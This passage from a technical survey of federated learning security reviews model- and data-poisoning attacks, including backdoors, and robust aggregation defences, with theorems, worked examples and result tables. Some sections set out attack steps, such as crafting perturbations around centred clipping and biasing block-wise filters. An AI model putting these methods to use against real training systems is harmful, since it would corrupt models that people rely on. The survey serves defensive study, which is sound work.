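| Bulyan | 95.3, 99.9 | 51.9, 84.3 |
| Krum | 95.2, 100 | 52.5, 95.1 |

Without an attack, accuracy was 96.1 per cent on MNIST and 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. The plain average again did best, but with z = 1 and α = 0.5 the backdoor worked against it on every triggered MNIST image, and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6 per cent.

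These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The CIFAR-10 network was weak even without an attack, so an operator might have overlooked a drop of four to eight points. Norm bounding, which several later studies include among their defences, removes the advantage of boosting because an update ten times too long no longer has more weight than any other. It does much less against an update whose length is already within the range of honest updates. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) replaced hand-chosen attack settings with ones that a policy learns against a simulated defence.

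### Updates that must come from data

A client that can only poison its data cannot boost its update. When Bhagoji and colleagues put 1,000 copies of the mislabelled sandal into the malicious client's data, the shared model did not learn the wrong label. Earlier attacks on centralised training had needed only about 50 poisoned examples. Fang and colleagues likewise found data poisoning much weaker than manipulating updates directly.

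One reason is that many vectors are not the gradient of any permitted dataset. In logistic regression with two classes, the gradient for one example is its input multiplied by p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, every coordinate of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, however many examples the client averages. An attacker limited to poisoned data therefore could not send the value of −54.2 used to control the plain average in the earlier example.

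With neural networks, an attacker who can only poison data is also limited by how few numbers each input contains. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 image consists of only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. An attacker would need at least 326 images to have as many free numbers as a model with a million parameters. Even that might not be enough, because pixel values are limited and the network's structure also makes some gradients impossible.

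### When poisoned data are as powerful as false updates

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that poisoned data can achieve as much as false updates in one class of systems. In personalised federated learning, each client i keeps its own model θᵢ, and the server keeps a shared model x. Training minimises

Σᵢ [Lᵢ(θᵢ) + c‖x − θᵢ‖²]

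The first term fits client i's model θᵢ to its data, and the second keeps θᵢ close to the shared model x. Client i sends the server the gradient of the second term with respect to x, which is 2c(x − θᵢ). Some θᵢ produces any vector the attacker wants to send, so the attacker only needs data that lead to that θᵢ.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The clients' losses are convex, and the learning rate is constant.
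- A client with enough honest data recovers the model that generated them to any desired accuracy, whatever the other clients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this for linear and logistic regression.
- The false updates converge to a fixed vector.

Under these assumptions, an attacker can bring the shared model to a chosen target with false updates if and only if it can bring the model as close as it likes to that target with poisoned data. The proof replaces the false updates with poisoned data in two steps. First, once the false updates have settled, a client whose own model stays at some fixed θ would send almost the same vector. Second, the attacker labels many inputs with the model θ, and training on them recovers θ.

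For example, nine honest clients have so much data that their models stay at 0, and the attacker wants the shared parameter x to be 1. Training stops where the updates add up to zero. At x = 1, each honest client sends 2c, so the attacker must send −18c. The attacker's update is 2c(1 − θ), where θ is the best fit to its data, so it needs data with θ = 10.

Such data may be easy to notice. In linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but with n clients its input must grow in proportion to n and its label in proportion to n². The attacker can keep the inputs at a normal size by using about n² examples instead of one.

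The theorem also covers a version with the plain distance c‖x − θᵢ‖, in which no update can be longer than c. Farhadkhani and colleagues tried both versions on MNIST with ten honest clients and an attacker who wanted every digit labelled as the next one. The attacker's false updates succeeded with the squared distance but failed with the plain distance. A good defence can stop both false updates and poisoned data, so the equivalence does not mean that poisoned data will succeed.

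Deep networks generally violate the second assumption. Swapping two neurons leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so the data cannot identify a unique model. The theorem can still apply to the last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can construct inputs with any internal representation it needs.

### Imitating false updates in neural networks

Bouaziz and colleagues tested how well poisoned images can imitate false updates in a whole network. The attacker calculates a malicious gradient, then adjusts the pixels of its images to bring their gradient as close to it as possible. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) had already used gradient matching for targeted attacks on centralised training. Bouaziz and colleagues also let the attacker use the current model to make new images at every step.

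One study trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and treated each example in a batch as a client. Under plain averaging, false gradients reduced the network's accuracy to chance even at 1 per cent of the batch. When poisoned images imitating the A Little Is Enough attack made up the same share, three of four runs diverged. Poisoned images meant to reverse the honest gradient slowed training slightly at most. Their weak effect may be because the attacker optimised only the angle between the total gradient and the honest one, and that angle hardly changes until the poisoned gradients are very large.

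When images imitating A Little Is Enough made up 5 per cent of the batch, Multi-Krum accepted 91 per cent of them, despite being set to tolerate 10 per cent malicious gradients, and accuracy fell drastically. But poisoned images did not ruin the model when the trainer used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. When 20 per cent of the images imitated A Little Is Enough, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1 to 62.1 per cent, though reaching it took 22 epochs instead of 4. False gradients reduced the model to guessing with or without Adam. So poisoned data can do as much damage as false updates in some networks, but less reliably.

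### Average loss and generalisation

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compare the two threats by how far the honest clients' average loss stays above its minimum. They prove that poisoned data can force an excess of order

(m/n) · ζ²/μ

Here ζ² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They also prove that a server using the trimmed mean and momentum can keep the excess to the same order even when malicious clients send arbitrary updates.

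The lower bound uses the same argument as the earlier example in which eight clients sent 0 and two sent 1. A poisoned client that sends 1 cannot be told apart from an honest one with unusual data, so poisoned data are enough to create the ambiguity. But "the same order" ignores constant factors. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the proofs give a lower bound of about 0.06ζ²/μ and an upper bound of 12ζ²/μ after long training, so arbitrary updates could still be much more harmful than poisoned data.

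*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* instead compares the threats by generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data. The analysis uses stability, the effect of replacing one honest training example. The server averages the n − m updates with the least variance in the direction where they differ most. The table shows how much instability the malicious clients add for convex losses, omitting constants and a factor that depends on the learning rate, gradient size and number of rounds.

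| Number of malicious clients | Arbitrary updates | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Below n/3 | At most √(m/(n − m)) | m/(n − m) |
| From n/3 to a fixed margin below n/2 | √(m/(n − m)) | m/(n − m) |
| Close to n/2 | At least √(m/(n − 2m)) | m/(n − m) |

When 1 per cent of clients are malicious, m/(n − m) is about 0.01 and its square root is about 0.1, but nobody has proved that an attack can reach the larger value. When between a third and a half of clients are malicious, the two expressions differ by a factor of at most 1.4. The proven gap becomes large only when almost half of the clients are malicious, which is rare in practice.

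An example with 15 clients, five of them malicious, shows where the gap comes from. The model has one parameter, the learning rate is 1, and each client's gradient is its one data value, which lies between −1 and 1. Five honest clients hold 1, the other five hold −1, and the malicious clients send 2. The server selects the ten values with the smallest variance, which are the five 1s and the five 2s, and averages them to 1.5. After five rounds the parameter has moved to −7.5.

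Now suppose one honest client's value changes from 1 to 0. The malicious clients notice this and send an enormous number. The server discards it and averages the honest values to −0.1, so the parameter ends at 0.5. Replacing one example therefore moves the final model by 8. Poisoned clients could move it by at most 6, because they cannot send 2 or change their behaviour in response. If the malicious clients send almost 3 instead of 2, the shift of 8 rises to almost 10.5.

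For data like these, the paper proves that the generalisation error equals the instability divided by 4(n − m). With five malicious clients, this gives at most 0.15 for poisoned data and up to 0.26 for arbitrary updates. With seven, the figures rise to 0.31 and 0.59. In the paper's simulations with 15 clients, arbitrary updates did more harm than poisoned data whenever there were one to seven malicious clients. The data and the loss were chosen to produce the worst case, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training.

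### Why the results are compatible

Under the 2022 theorem, the attacker can choose its poisoned data to suit the honest data, so it could use different poisoned datasets before and after the honest value changes. In the stability analysis, the poisoned data must stay the same when an honest example changes, while clients that send arbitrary updates can change them in response. The theorem also concerns personalised models, in which a client with the right data can send vectors that the bounded gradients in the 15-client example rule out.

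The 2024 result is about the direction of each training step, which both threats can distort by a similar amount. Its main analysis assumes that honest clients draw new examples in every round, so it does not measure how much the model depends on any one example in a fixed training set.

A server could block arbitrary updates by requiring each client to provide a zero-knowledge proof that it computed its update from data it committed to before training. The proof would not reveal the data. This requirement would also block the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, which needs new images at every step. But a client could still commit to poisoned data, so the server would also need a robust aggregation rule.

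## How robust aggregation limits the best possible attack

A proof can bound the damage an attacker can do even if nobody has found the best attack. Such a proof usually shows that the server's error stays below some multiple of the spread of the honest updates, not that the server recovers their average. A server can therefore reduce the possible damage by choosing an aggregation rule with a smaller multiple, or by making the honest updates more alike before combining them.

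### A limit that covers every attack

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express this limit as one number for each rule. As before, g is the average of the n − m honest updates, σ² is their mean squared distance from g, and a is the server's output. A rule has the robustness coefficient κ if

‖a − g‖² ≤ κσ²

for any n vectors and any choice of n − m of them as the honest ones. If κ is 4, for example, the output is never more than 2σ from the honest average.

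The inequality must hold for every possible honest group because the server does not know which clients are honest. It puts no restriction on the other m vectors, so it holds whether the attacker found them with a formula, a line search or a trained policy, and whether or not the attacker saw the honest updates. It also holds in every round, so an attacker cannot avoid it by planning ahead.

The table gives the values that Allouah and colleagues prove, with r = m/(n − 2m), and works them out for 100 clients.

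| Rule | κ | m = 5 | m = 20 | m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, b = m | 6r(1 + r) | 0.35 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Krum, with one more neighbour than the original | 6(1 + r) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 18 |
| Median and geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.5 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Lower bound for any rule | r | 0.06 | 0.33 | 2 |

The proof for the trimmed mean shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose q malicious values survive trimming for some parameter. The server then removed at most m − q malicious values, so at least q of the m values it cut at each end were honest. Each surviving malicious value lies between an honest value cut at the bottom and another cut at the top, and one of those two is at least as far from the honest average. The squared distances of the surviving malicious values therefore add up to no more than those of the removed honest values, which are already part of the honest spread. Only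 these two groups, at most 3m values in total, make the output differ from the honest average.

The lower bound comes from the earlier example in which eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If the eight are honest, they all agree, so the definition allows no error and the server must output exactly 0. If the two that sent 1 are honest, the honest average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. An output of 0.125 would halve the worst error in this example, but it would violate the definition when the eight are honest.

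For Krum and the two medians, κ does not approach zero even when almost all clients are honest. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, 50 honest clients send +1, and one malicious client also sends +1. All three rules output 1, which is one σ from the honest average of 0. The trimmed mean outputs about 0.01.

The proven limits allow larger errors than the attacks described so far cause. With 20 of 100 clients malicious and normally distributed values, the best single-round attack moves the trimmed mean by about 0.42σ, while the proven limit is 1.63σ. For Krum the gap can be smaller. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' test with 27 of 57 clients malicious, κ is 60, which allows an error of 7.7σ, and their attack on a single parameter could reach an estimated 5.2σ. The attacker can therefore move one parameter by more than a thousand standard deviations without violating Krum's bound, because the bound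 limits the length of the error but not its direction, and σ grows with the number of parameters even though κ does not.

### The error that no rule removes

A limit on each round also gives a limit on the whole run. Suppose every honest client computes its gradient on all its data, so that honest updates differ only because the clients' datasets do. Let ζ² be the largest variance that these differences cause. Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds with a suitable learning rate, the server can pick a model x̂ at which the gradient of the honest loss satisfies

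‖∇L(x̂)‖² ≤ 4κζ² + C/T

where C depends on the curvature of the loss and on how far above its minimum training starts. Longer training removes the second term but not the first. If clients use random batches and momentum, the same first term appears with a factor of 36 instead of 4, and the result holds only on average.

The factors can make the guarantee weak. For the median with 20 of 100 clients malicious, the first term is about 28ζ², so the theorem guarantees only that the final gradient has norm at most about 5.3ζ. An untrained model may already satisfy that. Even a small gradient does not guarantee an accurate model, because a neural network's loss can be flat at a poor solution.

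A better rule could reduce the first term but not eliminate it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that for any training algorithm, there are clients and losses for which the squared gradient stays at least of order (m/n)ζ². This bound comes from the same ambiguity as in the example of zeros and ones, and more rounds don't resolve it because they only repeat the same evidence.

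The error can vanish if one model suits all honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues replace the fixed limit ζ² with one proportional to the squared length of the honest gradient, so that clients increasingly agree as training approaches the solution. If the factor of proportionality is small enough for the share of malicious clients, training reaches a point where the honest gradient is zero. They argue that large networks typically meet this condition because they can fit every client's data at once. Their argument is plausible for clients whose data differ in kind, such as different digits. It fails if two clients label the same input differently, since no model can fit both.

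The exception also requires the aggregation rule to become more accurate as the honest updates converge, which the median and trimmed mean do automatically. A rule that accepts any update within a fixed distance fails this requirement, because the deviation it allows the attacker stays the same while the honest gradient shrinks.

### Averaging each client's gradients over time

The part of the spread that comes from random batches is easier to reduce. With momentum, client i sends a running average of its gradients:

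mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

If β is 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, then 0.081 and so on. This weighting multiplies the variance of independent errors by the sum of the squared weights, which is (1 − β)/(1 + β) = 0.053 after many rounds. Their standard deviation falls to 0.23 of its original value, or to 0.07 if β is 0.99.

The weights add up to one, so momentum does not reduce anything that stays the same from round to round, including the differences between datasets. Suppose random batches cause nine tenths of the variance and datasets cause the rest. Momentum of 0.9 then cuts the total standard deviation to 38 per cent of its original value, and no amount of momentum can cut it below 32 per cent.

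A constant malicious push also keeps its full strength under momentum, which makes it easier to notice. If honest updates differ only through random batches, a push that was one standard deviation from the honest mean without momentum is 4.4 standard deviations away with it. An attacker who knows about the momentum will send a smaller push that fits the reduced spread. The defence then reduces the final error of an attack like A Little Is Enough to about a quarter of what it would be without momentum.

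In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a server needs some kind of memory. They consider every algorithm whose result would not change if someone reshuffled the clients' names in each round. This includes training with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or Bulyan on plain gradients. With these algorithms, the final loss can stay above its minimum by an amount of order (m/n)σ²/μ, where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss, even when the clients have identical data and the loss is simple and convex. With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the error falls towards zero as the run gets longer. This requires moving β closer to 1 and lowering the learning rate, so the full guarantee does not hold for a fixed β of 0.9.

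The theorem also assumes that the same clients are malicious in every round. If the attacker can control different clients in each round, each client's history is useless and the lower bound applies to all algorithms. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Registration does not solve a related problem in cross-device learning, where a phone that the server selects once in a thousand rounds cannot build up a useful running average.

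Momentum makes each malicious push smaller, but it also helps the attacker by keeping the pushes slightly more aligned from one round to the next. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) measured this alignment for the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average was 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 with β = 0.9. When the push was reversed in every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally. The attack's strength therefore comes mainly from pushing in a consistent direction over many rounds.

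### Averaging across clients

The server can reduce the effect of differences between clients' datasets by averaging some updates together before it applies its rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, the server shuffles the clients, divides them into groups of s, averages the updates within each group and passes the group averages to the rule. On average, this divides the variance among all-honest groups by s. However, one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average. With 20 of 100 clients malicious and groups of two, about 18 of the 50 groups contain a malicious client, so the share of bad inputs rises from 20 to 36 per cent. Groups of three could raise it above half.

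The table shows test accuracy on MNIST in per cent, before and after bucketing with groups of two. The attack is mimicry by 5 of 25 clients. The last column has no attack, but some digits are much rarer than others.

| Rule | Mimic attack | No attack, rare digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7, 92.7 | 98.8, 98.7 |
| Krum | 37.3, 53.2 | 89.9, 93.3 |
| Median | 64.3, 78.6 | 80.4, 95.6 |
| Geometric median | 78.9, 91.2 | 82.6, 97.3 |

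Bucketing helps every robust rule here, yet the plain average still does best.

Allouah and colleagues object that random groups reduce the spread only on average. If four clients send 1, 1, −1 and −1, one of the three ways of pairing them puts equal values together and leaves the spread unchanged. An attacker who waits for such rounds can do more damage. Allouah and colleagues instead propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − m updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. A malicious update can enter an honest client's average only if it is at least as close as an honest update it displaces, which limits the harm it can do to that average.

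They prove that mixing changes the coefficient from κ to at most

κ′ = 8m(κ + 1)/(n − m)

Mixing greatly improves the median's guarantee when few clients are malicious. With one malicious client in 100, the median's coefficient falls from 4.1 to 0.4. But with 20 in 100, it rises from 7 to 16, so the proven limit gets worse. Mixing improves the median's guarantee only if fewer than about a tenth of clients are malicious, and it never improves the guarantee for the trimmed mean.

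Mixing also has both good and bad effects in the earlier example with seven honest values and four malicious clients that all send −0.15. Without mixing, Krum outputs −0.15, although the honest average is 0.9. With mixing, Krum outputs 0.11, so the model at least moves in the right direction. But the median's output falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because malicious values have entered the averages of honest clients near the middle.

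In experiments, mixing does much better than expected from its formula. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, momentum of 0.9 and very different data at each client. The five attacks were sign flipping, label flipping, mimicry, and versions of A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation with optimised factors. The table gives each combination's accuracy in per cent under the attack that damaged it most.

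| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Without malicious clients, the plain average reached 98.0 per cent. Reporting the worst result across several attacks is good practice, because a defence can do very well against four attacks and fail against a fifth. The geometric median alone kept 92.0 per cent under A Little Is Enough, compared with 81.3 per cent with mixing, but it did badly under sign flipping.

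But the tests did not include Min-Max, Min-Sum or an attack designed against mixing, and each figure is the highest accuracy reached during the run. The proof also does not explain the improvement at a malicious share of 24 per cent. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean.

Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so it costs about as much as Krum.

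### Clipping around a reference point

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule that neither ranks updates nor discards any. In centred clipping, the server starts from a reference point v, normally its own output from the previous round, and computes

a = v + (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)

Each client can move the output towards its own update by at most τ/n. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, together they can move it by at most 0.2τ, however large their updates are. The server needs only one pass through the updates.

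The proof covers a malicious share m/n of up to 10 per cent and bounds the squared error by 4,000 times m/n times the mean squared distance between two honest updates. With 10 per cent malicious clients, the output could therefore be up to 20 times as far from the honest average as two honest updates typically are from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make the constant small, so the real limit is probably much lower, but the proven bound alone is too loose to reassure an operator.

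The rule also needs a good threshold τ. If τ is too large, malicious clients can strongly influence the output, and if it is too small, the output hardly moves from v. Karimireddy and colleagues found similar final accuracy for thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, but their attackers did not adapt to the threshold. When Yang and colleagues tested a related rule against attackers that did adapt, the threshold made a large difference.

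Özfatura and colleagues found a weakness in the reference point v. Most attacks add a perturbation p to the honest average g. Measured from v, the resulting update is the sum of a useful step g − v and the harmful p, and clipping shortens both by the same factor. For example, if g − v has length 3, p has length 1 at a right angle to it, and the clipping threshold τ is 1, the clipped update contains 0.95 of useful movement and only 0.32 of harmful movement. If the attacker sends v + p instead, the update is within the threshold, so it keeps all of p and contains no useful movement.

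The attacker can calculate v from two successive models and the learning rate, since the last change to the model is −γv. Özfatura and colleagues choose p in three steps:

1. The attacker picks a target vector between v and the current honest average.
2. It takes a vector of ones and removes the part that points along the target, which leaves a perturbation at a right angle to it.
3. It scales this perturbation and adds it to v, or to a point between v and g if the server uses a rule that checks each coordinate.

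Clipping depends only on distance, so it limits a sideways step the same way as a useful one. With momentum, v changes slowly, and so does the direction at a right angle to it, so the pushes accumulate. Each push also shifts the next reference point. Comparing directions would not easily reveal the attackers, because with β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1 the malicious updates had an average similarity of 0.77 to the reference, on the same scale as above, compared with only 0.2 for the honest average.

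Özfatura and colleagues report that the attack lowers accuracy by up to 33 per cent in image classification and also works against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. To counter it, they propose making the reference point unpredictable. The server sorts clients by their similarity to v, forms groups and clips the groups in turn, so that each group's reference point depends on the groups before it. This helps only while the attacker cannot predict the grouping.

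### Looking for the main direction of variance

Malicious clients that all send the same vector stay close to the honest updates, but their shared deviation adds a large variance in one direction. Suppose 20 of 100 clients send g + p, where p has length σ, and the honest updates differ only by independent random errors. The malicious updates produce a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × σ² = 0.16σ² along p. The errors of the 80 honest clients are spread over 79 directions, with a variance of about 0.01σ² in each. The direction with the largest variance therefore points from the honest updates to the malicious ones. To hide, the attacker would have to shorten p to roughly σ/4.

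Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, divide-and-conquer, uses this fact. The server

1. picks a random sample of coordinates and keeps only those from each update,
2. subtracts the mean and finds the direction in which the updates vary most,
3. measures how far each update lies from the mean along that direction and removes the most distant ones,
4. repeats this with new samples if it wishes, and averages the full updates of the clients that it kept every time.

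A known result about separating two distributions supports the method. Let s² be the largest variance of either group in any single direction and ε the malicious share. The server can separate the groups, with a small proportion of errors, if the squared distance between their means is at least 6s²/ε. The argument is that a malicious group closer than this does little harm. But the result applies to whole distributions, and a server with 50 or 100 clients has only a small sample of each.

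Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack against their own defence, divide-and-conquer. The attacker moves along a fixed perturbation direction and searches for the scaling factor at which the defence removes the fewest malicious updates. The attacker knows the algorithm but not which coordinates the server will sample. With 20 per cent malicious clients and full knowledge of the honest updates, this attack did the most damage of those they tried on each dataset below. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the best of the older rules and for divide-and-conquer.

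| Dataset and model | Best older rule | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 11.6 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 4.4 | 1.9 |

These are strong results, especially because they include an adaptive attack. The server sampled 10,000 coordinates once and removed exactly as many updates as there were malicious clients, so it needed to know that number. The attacker searched along only one line.

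All clients in these tests held similar data. When clients hold different data, the honest updates may vary mainly in one direction. If that direction accounts for 30 per cent of σ², its variance in the example above is 0.24σ², more than the attack's 0.16σ². The server then checks the wrong direction and removes honest clients with unusual data. On FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim a substantial improvement over older rules only against attackers who cannot see the honest updates. The STRIKE attack later broke the defence on that dataset.

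A server can find the main direction of 100 updates from a 100 × 100 table of inner products, because the updates span at most 100 dimensions even if each contains a million numbers. This takes about as much computation as Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr nevertheless consider it essential to sample coordinates, on the grounds that a full spectral analysis of updates that large would be too slow.

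Other spectral filters give stronger guarantees than κ does. They bound the error by the largest spread in any one direction instead of the total spread σ, which is much larger when the differences are distributed over many directions. These filters are slow for large models, so practical versions split the coordinates into blocks and filter each block separately.

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents HIDRA, an attack that exploits this shortcut. The attacker adds to every block a bias small enough for the filter to tolerate. The blocks are filtered separately, so the squared errors add up. If each of 1,000 blocks allows an error as large as the original filter would allow for the whole vector, the total error can be √1000, or about 32, times as large. The paper shows by analysis and experiment that the total bias comes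 close to the theoretical upper limit for such split filters, and that it degrades the model. Few known attacks so nearly match the proven worst case, so here the guarantee describes the real danger well. The attack depends on the splitting, so its success is little evidence of how filters that examine the whole vector would perform.

### Trusted data on the server

All the limits above assume that the server has no information except the updates. In the example with eight zeros and two ones, even a few trustworthy data points could show whether the answer is closer to 0 or to 0.25.

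FLTrust uses such data to compute the server's own update, u₀. Client i's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update uᵢ and u₀, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The server then rescales every update to the length of u₀ and takes the weighted average. Every update with nonzero weight points at least partly in the direction of u₀, so the average does too. Even a malicious majority therefore cannot make the average point against u₀, a guarantee that no rule can give without trusted information.

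Malicious clients can still push the output sideways. Random error makes the angle between an honest update and u₀ large, but an attacker can send a vector with no random error. Suppose the random error in an honest update is three times as long as the true gradient g, and each malicious client sends g plus a perpendicular perturbation as long as g. The malicious update's cosine with u₀ is then about 2.2 times that of an honest one. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, they get 36 per cent of the total weight, and rescaling also lengthens their updates. The output ends up about 29 degrees away from g, compared with 11 degrees under plain averaging. This may help explain why FLTrust gave malicious and honest clients similar weights in Xie, Fang and Gong's long runs.

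If u₀ points in the wrong direction because some classes are missing or rare in the server's data, as in Mouri and colleagues' test, FLTrust gives more weight to clients with the same gap and less to those whose data could fill it. Özfatura and colleagues add that many federated systems exist because the data are too private to collect, so the server may have no representative sample.

The 2026 defence EnCAgg relies on two known honest clients instead of clean data. A group of hospitals could probably name two such members, but the operator of a phone keyboard would have to run its own devices. In both cases the trusted clients must resemble the others, or the server will misjudge how much clients normally differ.

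## How well the attacks work in realistic tests

Most of the results so far come from experiments in which researchers simulate 50 to 100 clients, make about 20 per cent of them malicious, include every client in every round and train a small image classifier. The attacker often sees all the honest updates. These experiments are good for finding weaknesses in an aggregation rule, but they are a poor guide to the risk for a phone keyboard with a billion users.

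Some common choices in test design make attacks or defences look stronger than they are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 30 per cent relied on MNIST, which is so easy that a model may learn it despite an attack. About half gave all clients similar data, and about 40 per cent used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24 per cent simulated cross-device learning.

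### The argument that large systems are safe

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that attackers cannot realistically control as large a share of clients as most papers assume. Two of the four authors had designed Min-Max and Min-Sum, and the other two worked at Google, which runs the Gboard keyboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25 per cent of its clients.

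To send false updates from real phones, an attacker has to break into their operating systems, rent a network of hacked phones, or buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them. The attacker must then avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach enough phones, but could probably also control the server, which the standard threat model assumes an attacker cannot do.

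Shejwalkar and colleagues compare earlier tests with what they consider practical:

| | Earlier tests | Practical range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction of the devices, or all organisations |
| Malicious share of devices | 20 to 50% | Up to 0.1% with poisoned data, up to 0.01% with false updates |
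| Attack on organisations | False updates | Poisoned data only |

The limit for poisoned data is higher because the attacker does not have to break into the training software. Both limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of real attackers. At $25 each, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before other expenses, which a government could easily afford.

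### Tests with thousands of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks within these limits. FEMNIST contains characters from 3,400 writers, and they divided each writer's characters among ten clients to get enough clients. They also designed attacks stronger than the existing ones. To create false updates, the attacker trains the current model to increase its loss on honest data, then searches for the scaling factor that moves the server's output farthest. To poison data, the attacker flips labels and adjusts the number of false examples to suit the aggregation rule.

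The table gives accuracy in per cent under plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% malicious | False updates, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper reports FEMNIST losses inconsistently. Its introduction gives the figures above, but its results section gives about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for false updates.

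Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in production, because most rounds include no malicious client. For false updates, this conclusion probably depends on their measure of accuracy, which is the highest reached in any round. They also state that a single malicious client stops all further learning under plain averaging by multiplying its update by a number as large as 10²⁰. With 0.01 per cent malicious clients, a FEMNIST run should include 2.5 malicious updates on average, and about 92 per cent of runs should include at least one. The reported accuracy of 73.4 per cent is therefore probably what the model reached before the first malicious update. An operator could recover that model only if they noticed the collapse and had kept a copy.

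Plain averaging is even more vulnerable when rounds are larger. The paper notes that production systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious, about 39 per cent of rounds of that size would include at least one, so the first malicious update would typically arrive within a few rounds.

The evidence for simple defences is much better. With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm bounding, no attack within the practical limits lowered accuracy by more than one point on any dataset. Even with 1 per cent malicious clients, accuracy usually fell by less than one point. Norm bounding, which only shortens long updates, did as well as the other two rules, and did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST with 10 per cent malicious clients.

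Norm bounding is also cheap. It processes each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent malicious clients to see whether small pushes would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm bounding lost less than 5 per cent. PoisonedFL, the attack with one fixed set of random signs, later ruined models protected by norm bounding, but in tests where one sixth of the clients were fake. If every malicious update is as long as the threshold allows, a sixth of the clients can push the average about 170 times as far per round as 0.1 per cent can, so the two results are compatible. PoisonedFL also pushes more consistently than the 2021 attacks, so it would be useful to test it with 0.1 per cent malicious clients.

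Poisoned data did little harm when the number of examples per client was realistic. With 1 per cent malicious clients, each using up to 1,000 times as many examples as an honest client, the damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible under every aggregation rule, including plain averaging. In the plain-averaging test on FEMNIST, each malicious client used 20,000 examples, compared with about 20 for an honest client. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend capping how many examples each client can use.

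In the cross-silo tests, 50 organisations trained a model on data from their customers, some of whom supplied poisoned data. The attacks had almost no effect, even under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test false updates from organisations, which they consider unlikely because the participants have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally.

That argument is weaker than the one about phones. A contract may deter a hospital from attacking, but it does not stop an intruder who hacks the hospital. In a group of ten hospitals, a single hacked one makes up 10 per cent of the clients and can control a plain average.

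### Fake clients and smaller systems

The cost argument assumes that an attacker needs real phones. Cao and Gong agree that an attacker is unlikely to control a large share of the genuine clients in a system with millions of users, so they propose using fake clients instead. *Fake or Compromised?* also considers fake clients a realistic threat.

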